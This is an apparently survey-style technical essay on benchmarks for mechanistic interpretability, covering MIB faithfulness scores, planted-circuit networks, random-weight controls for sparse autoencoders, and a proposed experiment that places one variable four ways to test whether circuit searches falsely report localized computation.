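MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, builds the preference for small circuits into its scores, although it takes most of its tasks from natural models. Let m be the margin by which the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the counterfactual input, N the full model, C a circuit and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Faithfulness is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

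so a circuit that recovers the full margin scores 1. Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and plot it against size. The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The *integrated circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. For example, EAP-IG reaches a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma 2. CMD penalizes circuits for exceeding the full model's performance, so it is the better measure for explaining everything the model does.

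If 1% of a network's edges carry a behaviour completely, a perfect search gets a CMD of about 0.01. If every edge contributes equally, a circuit with 20% of the edges recovers 20% of the margin, whichever edges it contains, and the CMD is 0.5 for both the best search and a random one. The score therefore depends on both how localized the behaviour is and how good the method is. Comparing methods on one task in one model is fair, but a bad score on a new task may mean only that the computation is distributed.

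On IOI, the best methods have a CMD of 0.01 to 0.03 in all four natural models, so a small part of each network recovers nearly all of the margin. The score doesn't show exactly how small that part is. A CMD of 0.03 is possible even if the circuits recover nothing until they contain more than 1% of the edges, and Chen and colleagues' sheaves for the same task contain under 4%. On the harder half of a set of school science questions, the best CMD is 0.18, but CMD can't distinguish between methods that work less well there and computation that is more spread out.

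### Do settings and rankings carry over?

The most obvious setting to tune on planted circuits is the threshold for keeping an edge, but the benchmarks give researchers little reason to tune it, because InterpBench's AUROC covers all thresholds and MIB averages over circuit sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition on MIB in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The main results list no planted-model scores for the new entries, so their designers evidently worked with natural models.

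The type of ablation is another setting, and here the planted model would have misled researchers. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with replacement activations that were either averages or taken from a counterfactual prompt. Averages did better on their planted IOI model, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73. Counterfactual prompts did better in all 11 combinations of task and natural model, and on GPT-2 small the CMD was 0.03 against 0.29. However, MIB also evaluates circuits on natural models with counterfactual prompts, which favours searches that use them.

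The table compares several methods across the planted IOI model and two natural ones. The information flow routes method makes no interventions and keeps an edge when one component's output closely resembles another's input.

| Method | Planted model (AUROC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) | Qwen 2.5 (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, varying activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
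| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with counterfactual prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, varying inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Mueller and colleagues tried ten methods on the three models. The rank correlation between the methods' scores on the planted model and on GPT-2 small is about 0, while the correlation between the planted model and Qwen 2.5 is about 0.65. Exact edge patching accounts for much of the disagreement with GPT-2 small, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.35. But the two natural models correlate with each other at only about 0.47, so the planted model predicted the ranking on Qwen better than GPT-2 small did.

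These correlations are rough because they come from ten methods and a single planted model, and AUROC and CMD measure different things. Still, they show that a ranking of methods on one network, planted or natural, is weak evidence for the ranking on another. Similarly, one competition entry, which scores whole paths through the network instead of single edges, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small and 0.57 on Qwen.

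### Searching for variables that may not be there

MIB's second track tests methods that look for a variable inside a vector of activations. In one task, two-digit addition, the hypothesized variable is the carry, which the activations may not contain. For example, 17 + 25 has a carry of 1 and 30 + 47 has a carry of 0, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change the first answer from 42 to 32.

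The table shows interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The variable in the middle column is the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question about an object's colour, and in the last column it is the country of a city named in the prompt. The "Coordinates" method learns which entries of the activation vector to select, and the "Sparse autoencoder" method learns which of the autoencoder's learned features to select.

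| Method | Carry | Position of the answer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 54% (65%) | 77% (91%) | 58% (64%) |
| Coordinates | 47% (58%) | 66% (73%) | 53% (59%) |
| Sparse autoencoder | 38% (55%) | 58% (65%) | 50% (57%) |
| The whole vector | 35% (45%) | 46% (68%) | 47% (53%) |

DAS usually did best, as expected, since it is the only method that learns its directions from the high-level model. Sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than plain coordinates. Mueller and colleagues found only weak evidence of the carry variable in Llama and chance-level results in Gemma 2. They conclude that these models may lack this variable or store it nonlinearly.

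So DAS with a linear map does not find localized structure everywhere. This safeguard weakens with more flexible maps. In the later competition, two nonlinear extensions of DAS raised the average for the country variable in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such maps may be learning the variable themselves, as Sutter and colleagues showed they can on untrained networks, and call for more controls.

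### Networks with nothing to find

A *negative control* is a test on a case where the method should find nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran one on a popular way of scoring sparse autoencoders and reported the result in their title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). The scoring procedure prompts a language model to describe what activates a feature, then uses a separate prompt to test whether a language model can recognize marked examples of the feature from that description. A high score usually counts as a sign that the autoencoder has found something meaningful.

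Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped across layers. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise at every occurrence. The gap between trained and random weights was clearer in the smallest models.

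The scores still mean something, because a random network passes on information about its input. Features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. The score measures whether someone can describe a feature, so it doesn't show that training produced the feature.

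Random baselines also score about as well as trained autoencoders on other measures. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values instead of randomizing the language model. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. On synthetic data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

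Some tests do pass this kind of control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched the raw coordinates of three language models for 175 features. With random weights, the same search found none in Qwen or Gemma and 11 in Mistral. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses three deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one that returns the true features as controls. A circuit benchmark could copy this design, but random weights would be the wrong control for distributed computation. A search that correctly finds nothing in a random network, which doesn't solve the task, might still report a small circuit in a network that solves it with many parts.

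### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to choose a method and its settings on planted circuits, then run it unchanged on a network known to distribute the computation. No published experiment seems to do this. Chen, Yang and colleagues come closest with their OR network, which has a known answer and two copies of the computation, but they used existing methods as they were, and the network has only two heads.

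*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* moves from planted networks to natural ones, comparing two networks' activations to measure whether they run the same algorithm. To calibrate the measure, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, then used InterpBench's training method to make 100 networks for each program. The measure clearly separated the programs that sort the numbers from those that count them. Average agreement was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs.

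On IOI, the procedure found high agreement within the GPT-2 and Pythia families (0.73 and 0.92) and low agreement between them (0.13), which matches earlier circuit studies. But all 600 networks used for calibration had planted circuits. On the natural models, the procedure also alters components outside the published circuit and assumes that this leaves the algorithm unchanged. If some of those components are backups, altering them changes part of the algorithm, and the calibration could not have revealed this.

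The evidence from these related experiments is stronger for some of the four concerns than for others. Searches that reward small circuits do report one copy where a network has two, and they did so before anyone validated them on planted models. Planted benchmarks don't penalize that error, and scoring against a single edge list can penalize circuits that work. There is little evidence that researchers have reused thresholds from planted models. The failure to find the carry shows that at least one validated method can find almost nothing. Whether planted benchmarks have strengthened the preference for small circuits remains untested.

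## Networks with a known answer that is spread out

The missing experiment requires networks that distribute a variable in a way researchers know beforehand. SIIT as Gupta and colleagues used it doesn't produce such networks, because it assigns every variable to a whole head or MLP layer and trains the other components to have no influence. Researchers have proposed several ways to loosen this arrangement and tried some.

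### Supervising a subspace

Gupta and colleagues suggest planting variables in subspaces instead of heads, which would let a benchmark test sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search (DAS) as well as circuit searches. The training needs only a small change. Instead of overwriting the whole activation at the aligned site, the IIT loss uses the DAS swap, which overwrites only the k rotated coordinates that should carry V. The target is still the high-level model's output when V takes its source value. The strictness loss uses the opposite swap:

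h_rest = R⁻¹ [ P·R·h_b + (I − P)·R·h_s ]

Here R is the rotation, P keeps the first k coordinates, and h_b and h_s are the site's activations on the base and source inputs. The swap keeps V and replaces everything else at the site, and the output must remain the correct answer for the base input. If the site also carries other variables of the algorithm, the swap must also leave their subspaces unchanged.

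Researchers can fix R at random before training or learn it together with the weights. If R is fixed, they know from the start which subspace holds V, and the constraint on the network should be small because training can rotate its other contents to fit. If R is learned, training can place V in any convenient subspace. Neither choice determines which heads write V into the subspace. One head could write all of it, or ten could write a tenth each. Researchers can therefore use the network to check methods that search for directions, but not methods that search for heads.

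In *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024) used the rotated swap with a learned R to train CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits an image. They wanted CLIP to prefer descriptions, which can replace an image for blind readers, to captions, which only add to it. They ran CLIP on an image with its caption, swapped in the subspace's value from a run with the description, and trained CLIP to give the result a higher score. They also trained the reverse swap. The original model preferred the description in 49.4% of cases and the trained one in about 87%, compared with about 90% for fine-tuning without swaps.

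They then estimated how much each word contributed to the score through the subspace and around it. In the model trained with swaps, the correlation with human concreteness ratings was 0.23 for contributions through the subspace and 0.10 for contributions around it. In the model trained without swaps, both correlations were 0.24. The swaps seem to have moved much of the distinction into the subspace. But no term in the loss swaps the rest of the activation, so the rest may carry the distinction too. The high-level model is also a single yes-or-no variable instead of an algorithm.

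The reverse combination appears in *Tracr-Injection* (Vergara-Browne and Soto, 2025), which swaps everything in the activation except the variables. Vergara-Browne and Soto compiled three programs with Tracr and fine-tuned GPT-2 large to contain the programs' variables. A learned linear map projects GPT-2's residual stream after each layer into a smaller space, where a loss pulls it towards the compiled model's stream after the corresponding layer. After the last of these layers, training keeps the part of the stream inside the mapped subspace and replaces the part outside it with the corresponding part from another input. Another loss term keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original.

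The programs count the letter "x", add two numbers and check whether brackets balance. GPT-2 large got almost none of these right before training. After training, it got 99.2%, 95.0% and 99.9% right, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Adding noise to the planted subspace hurt performance much more than adding it to random directions. On unfamiliar inputs, the bracket model got 96.6% to 99.1% right, compared with 75.3% to 88.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. But the counting model got only 2.8% right on sequences three times as long, and the addition model 0.9% on four-digit sums. Some of the unfamiliar tests are beyond the compiled programs too. Still, Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that far from the training data the model doesn't represent the same variables, so the planted program is a known answer only for inputs like those in training.

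A looser kind of supervision constrains only the activations. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) places labelled concepts in predetermined directions or dimensions by penalizing activation elsewhere. The penalty determines where a concept is represented but doesn't test how later layers use it. Nobody seems to have published a benchmark that trains known algorithms with both rotated swaps.

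### Several circuits through one MLP

Another way to mix variables is to use one component for several tasks. Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained transformers in which circuits for different tasks share an MLP, hoping that its neurons would become polysemantic. The four tasks were checking whether brackets balance, checking whether opening brackets outnumber closing ones, removing adjacent duplicates, and removing every repeated token. The first token specifies the task, and one head is assigned to read it. Each head in the circuits serves only one task.

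Swaps between tasks can require the high-level model to check brackets in a string of letters. This happens when the head that reads the task token takes its activation from a bracket input. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced the letters with random brackets, but the network never receives those brackets, so that part of its target looks unlearnable.

They could have forced polysemantic neurons by assigning variables to subspaces that overlap on the same neurons, but they wanted the mixing to arise from training. They ran out of time to check whether it did. The losses don't require mixing, because they swap the MLP's whole output, and an MLP with separate neurons for each task could still satisfy them. But only one task is active on any input, and Elhage and colleagues' toy networks most readily overlapped features that never occur together. Whether these MLPs did the same probably depends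 on whether they had enough neurons to keep the tasks separate. One could test this by swapping single neurons on inputs from each task and counting those that affect more than one task.

In a footnote, they raise a "chicken-and-egg" problem. If a sparse autoencoder trained on such a network doesn't find the expected features, the autoencoder may be poor, or SIIT may not have produced those features. InterpBench avoids some of this problem because it scores heads and MLP layers, which the training swapped directly. No such swap tests a feature inside an MLP. If training had supervised the feature's direction, and swaps along that direction changed the answer as the algorithm requires, a miss would more likely be due to the autoencoder.

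In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) start with separate neurons to create mixed ones with a reference answer. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight strongest can fire at each token. They then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the middle layer. This MLP has to represent the layer's neurons with one-eighth as many, and its normalized error was 0.078.

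To see how, they measured which neurons in the small MLP were active when a given original neuron fired. On average, about 20 small-MLP neurons accounted for 80% of an original neuron's pattern, and about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of a small-MLP neuron's pattern. One small-MLP neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. The answer key is therefore a list of neurons that the small MLP mixes. The list is based on which neurons are active together, not on swaps, so it shows where an original neuron's information went but not how the small MLP uses it.

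The original sparse network is already enough to tell good methods from poor ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' comparison on the sparse layer, sparse autoencoders learned directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.47 to the neurons' true output vectors, while transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, reached 0.71. The sparse layer's computation has the form both methods assume, so testing them on spread-out features would require running them on the small MLP.

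### Concentrating a circuit that already exists

Anders and Garriga-Alonso also asked whether SIIT could fine-tune GPT-2 small so that the published circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) does nearly all of the task. The high-level model would be the published algorithm, with each step aligned to a whole class of heads, such as the S-inhibition heads. The strictness loss would train the other heads not to affect the output on IOI prompts, and another loss term would preserve the model's predictions on other text. Because the heads in a class would be swapped together, they could still divide the work as they do now.

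Unlike InterpBench models, such a network would still have to do everything else GPT-2 does. No one seems to have published this experiment. Senthil Kumar's condensed circuits come close, but in that training the model's own connections determined which heads stayed.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, also concentrate a model's existing computation without choosing where it ends up. They put a gate on every attention link between two tokens. The head's own scores determine how likely the gate is to open, and training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss near its original value. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo 7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

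Draye and colleagues then looked for the fewest components that account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer on particular tasks. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. A sparse model and its denser counterpart are useful for testing search methods because they make nearly the same predictions but differ in how concentrated their computation is. If a method found equally small circuits in both, there would be reason to doubt it. But the true circuit sizes are unknown, since the reported sizes also come from a search.

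### Making the whole network sparse

Sparse attention still leaves the weights dense. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, without choosing where in the model each computation would happen. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of every weight matrix, gradually tightening the limit until the sparsest models had about one weight in a thousand left. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

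They tested 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each, they learned which neurons, attention channels and reads or writes of the residual stream to keep, and fixed the others at their averages. At the same prediction loss, circuits in sparse models had about 16 times fewer connections than those in dense ones. The circuit for closing a string with the right quote mark, single or double, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotes, and another detects which kind they are. An attention head in layer 10 then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

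The circuit for nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure from the mechanism is better evidence than finding a small circuit alone.

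Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, and they had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Some concepts in the sparse models were still spread across several nodes that also served other tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists unstable training and poor scalability as the main limits of the approach. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

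These networks are useful as a testbed because their circuits come from training on text and nobody placed them. But the sparsity penalty pushes towards localization, just as the strictness loss does. The circuits are also found by pruning, so the answer key depends on the kind of search that it would be used to check. A preliminary experiment with *bridges*, linear maps that translate between the activations of a sparse model and a dense one at every layer, is the most relevant to distributed computation. When Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and carried the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other quote. The effect was weaker on a second task. With better bridges, a readable circuit in the sparse model might serve as the answer key for a spread-out one in the dense model.

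### One algorithm, placed four ways

A test of localization bias would hold the program and architecture fixed and vary only how spread out the computation is. None of these networks allows that. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* holds the program fixed but varies the architecture.

Take a task with an intermediate number V, and let the network output V directly. Four heads in one layer are the only components that may write it. Training places V in one of four ways:

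1. Head A carries all of V.
2. A random direction of the residual stream just after the layer carries V, and the heads may divide the writing as they like.
3. Each of the four heads carries V/4, and later layers add the four outputs.
4. Heads A, B and C each carry a complete copy, head D is idle, and later layers use the value that at least two copies agree on.

Existing methods could train the last two networks if the high-level model describes how the computation is spread out. For the split network, the high-level model adds four variables, each equal to V/4. For the redundant network, it takes a majority vote over three copies of V. Each variable aligns with its own head, and training swaps the outputs of random sets of heads at once. The split network has to output a real number, because swapping one head's output from a V = 4 input into a V = 3 run gives 3.25.

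With V = 3 in the base and V = 7 in the source, the trained networks should respond as follows:

| Placement | One head swapped | Two heads swapped | All four swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 7 for A, 3 for any other | 7 if A is included, otherwise 3 | 7 |
| Random direction | Not fixed by training | Not fixed by training | 7 |
| Split over four heads | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Three copies | 3 | 7 if both hold copies, otherwise 3 | 7 |

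In the split network, each head contributes 0.75 on the base input and 1.75 on the source input, so swapping one head gives 3 × 0.75 + 1.75 = 4. A method that reports a single head therefore misses three quarters of the effect. In the redundant network, swapping a single reported head has no effect.

The usual recovery score is the share of true sites that a method finds. Next to it, one can define a *false-localization rate*:

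false-localization rate = (runs that report some, but not all, of the true sites) / (all runs on networks with several true sites)

A method that always returns the head with the highest score has 100% recovery on the one-head network, so it would get a perfect score on a benchmark made only of such networks. Its recovery is 25% on the split network and 33% on the redundant one, and its false-localization rate is 100%. A method that always returns every head would have a false-localization rate of zero, so the score must also count wrongly reported heads.

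The false-localization rate deliberately excludes cases where a method finds nothing. Suppose a researcher sets the threshold at half of the full effect because that works well on one-head networks. On the split network, each head falls below the threshold, so the method may return nothing. This lowers recovery, but the method hasn't claimed that V is localized. To test whether the choice of benchmark matters, one could tune each method on one-head networks only, tune it again on all four kinds, and compare the false-localization rates on new networks.

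Equal heads also create ties. A method that breaks these ties by list order, as in the comparison that Sheng and Fu corrected, would return the same head of the split network in every run, so its choice would look like a stable finding.

The second network tests methods that search for directions. If base and source differ only in V at that site, swapping one coordinate moves V toward its source value by a fraction equal to the squared cosine between that coordinate and the true direction. Swapping a coordinate with a cosine of 0.5 moves V from 3 to 4, a quarter of the way to the source value, which is the same result as swapping one head of the split network. In a stream of 64 dimensions, the average coordinate would move V only to about 3.06.

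The training time seems manageable. Twenty random seeds for each of the four placements make 80 networks, which would take 80 to 640 hours on one graphics card at the usual training times for InterpBench models. The planted IOI model that Mueller and colleagues trained took 70 hours, and at that rate the total would be 5,600 hours. Failed training, which ruled out most of Tan and colleagues' programs, could be a bigger problem. If the split version fails more often than the one-head version, the networks that train successfully will no longer be matched, so the comparison should include only tasks learned under all four placements.

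### Has the network found another solution?

Showing that the spread-out network spreads V as intended is harder than training it. Suppose each of the four heads instead specializes in a quarter of the inputs, writing all of V there and nothing elsewhere. For a base and source from the same quarter, swapping the specialist gives 7 and swapping any other head gives 3. The average over the four heads is 4, which is what every swap should give in the split network, so a researcher who checked only average effects would accept the wrong network. The difference is visible in the individual swaps and in a squared-error loss, which would average 3 on these swaps instead of 0.

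InterpBench's spam model seems to have a route outside the heads that decides the answer only when the heads supply nothing usable. Swaps can't expose a route like this. The natural test is to remove all four heads and see whether the answers become useless.

One could also remove a circuit and search what remains. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections of each circuit it had found and ran EAP-IG again. The second search found almost nothing in all four models. The paper notes that this doesn't exclude a backup that needs a different objective, other data or a much larger set of connections. The check is also a problem for a benchmark because it relies on the kind of search being tested.

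A small task avoids part of this. The puzzle with two pairs of shapes has only 6,561 pairs of base and source. Four heads have 16 subsets, so 104,976 runs would cover every possible swap of whole heads, leaving no unfamiliar inputs on which the mechanism could change. More than one description would still fit the results. A network whose four heads each write V/4 also fits an algorithm in which each of two pairs of heads writes V/2, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work showing that one network can fit several algorithms. The answer key therefore has to specify the level of detail at which it counts as correct.

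As a control, researchers could write the weights for the same four placements by hand, as Chen, Yang and colleagues did for their two-head gates, and run each method on both the hand-written and trained versions. If a method reports only one head in the hand-written split network, the method is at fault, because the other three can be read directly from the weights. If it errs only on the trained version, training may have produced something else, or the method may work poorly on trained weights. The next step would then be to inspect individual swaps in the trained networks. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) uses a related arrangement for a different purpose, with a synthetic benchmark constructed so that the evaluator knows which units are critical, redundant or replaceable.
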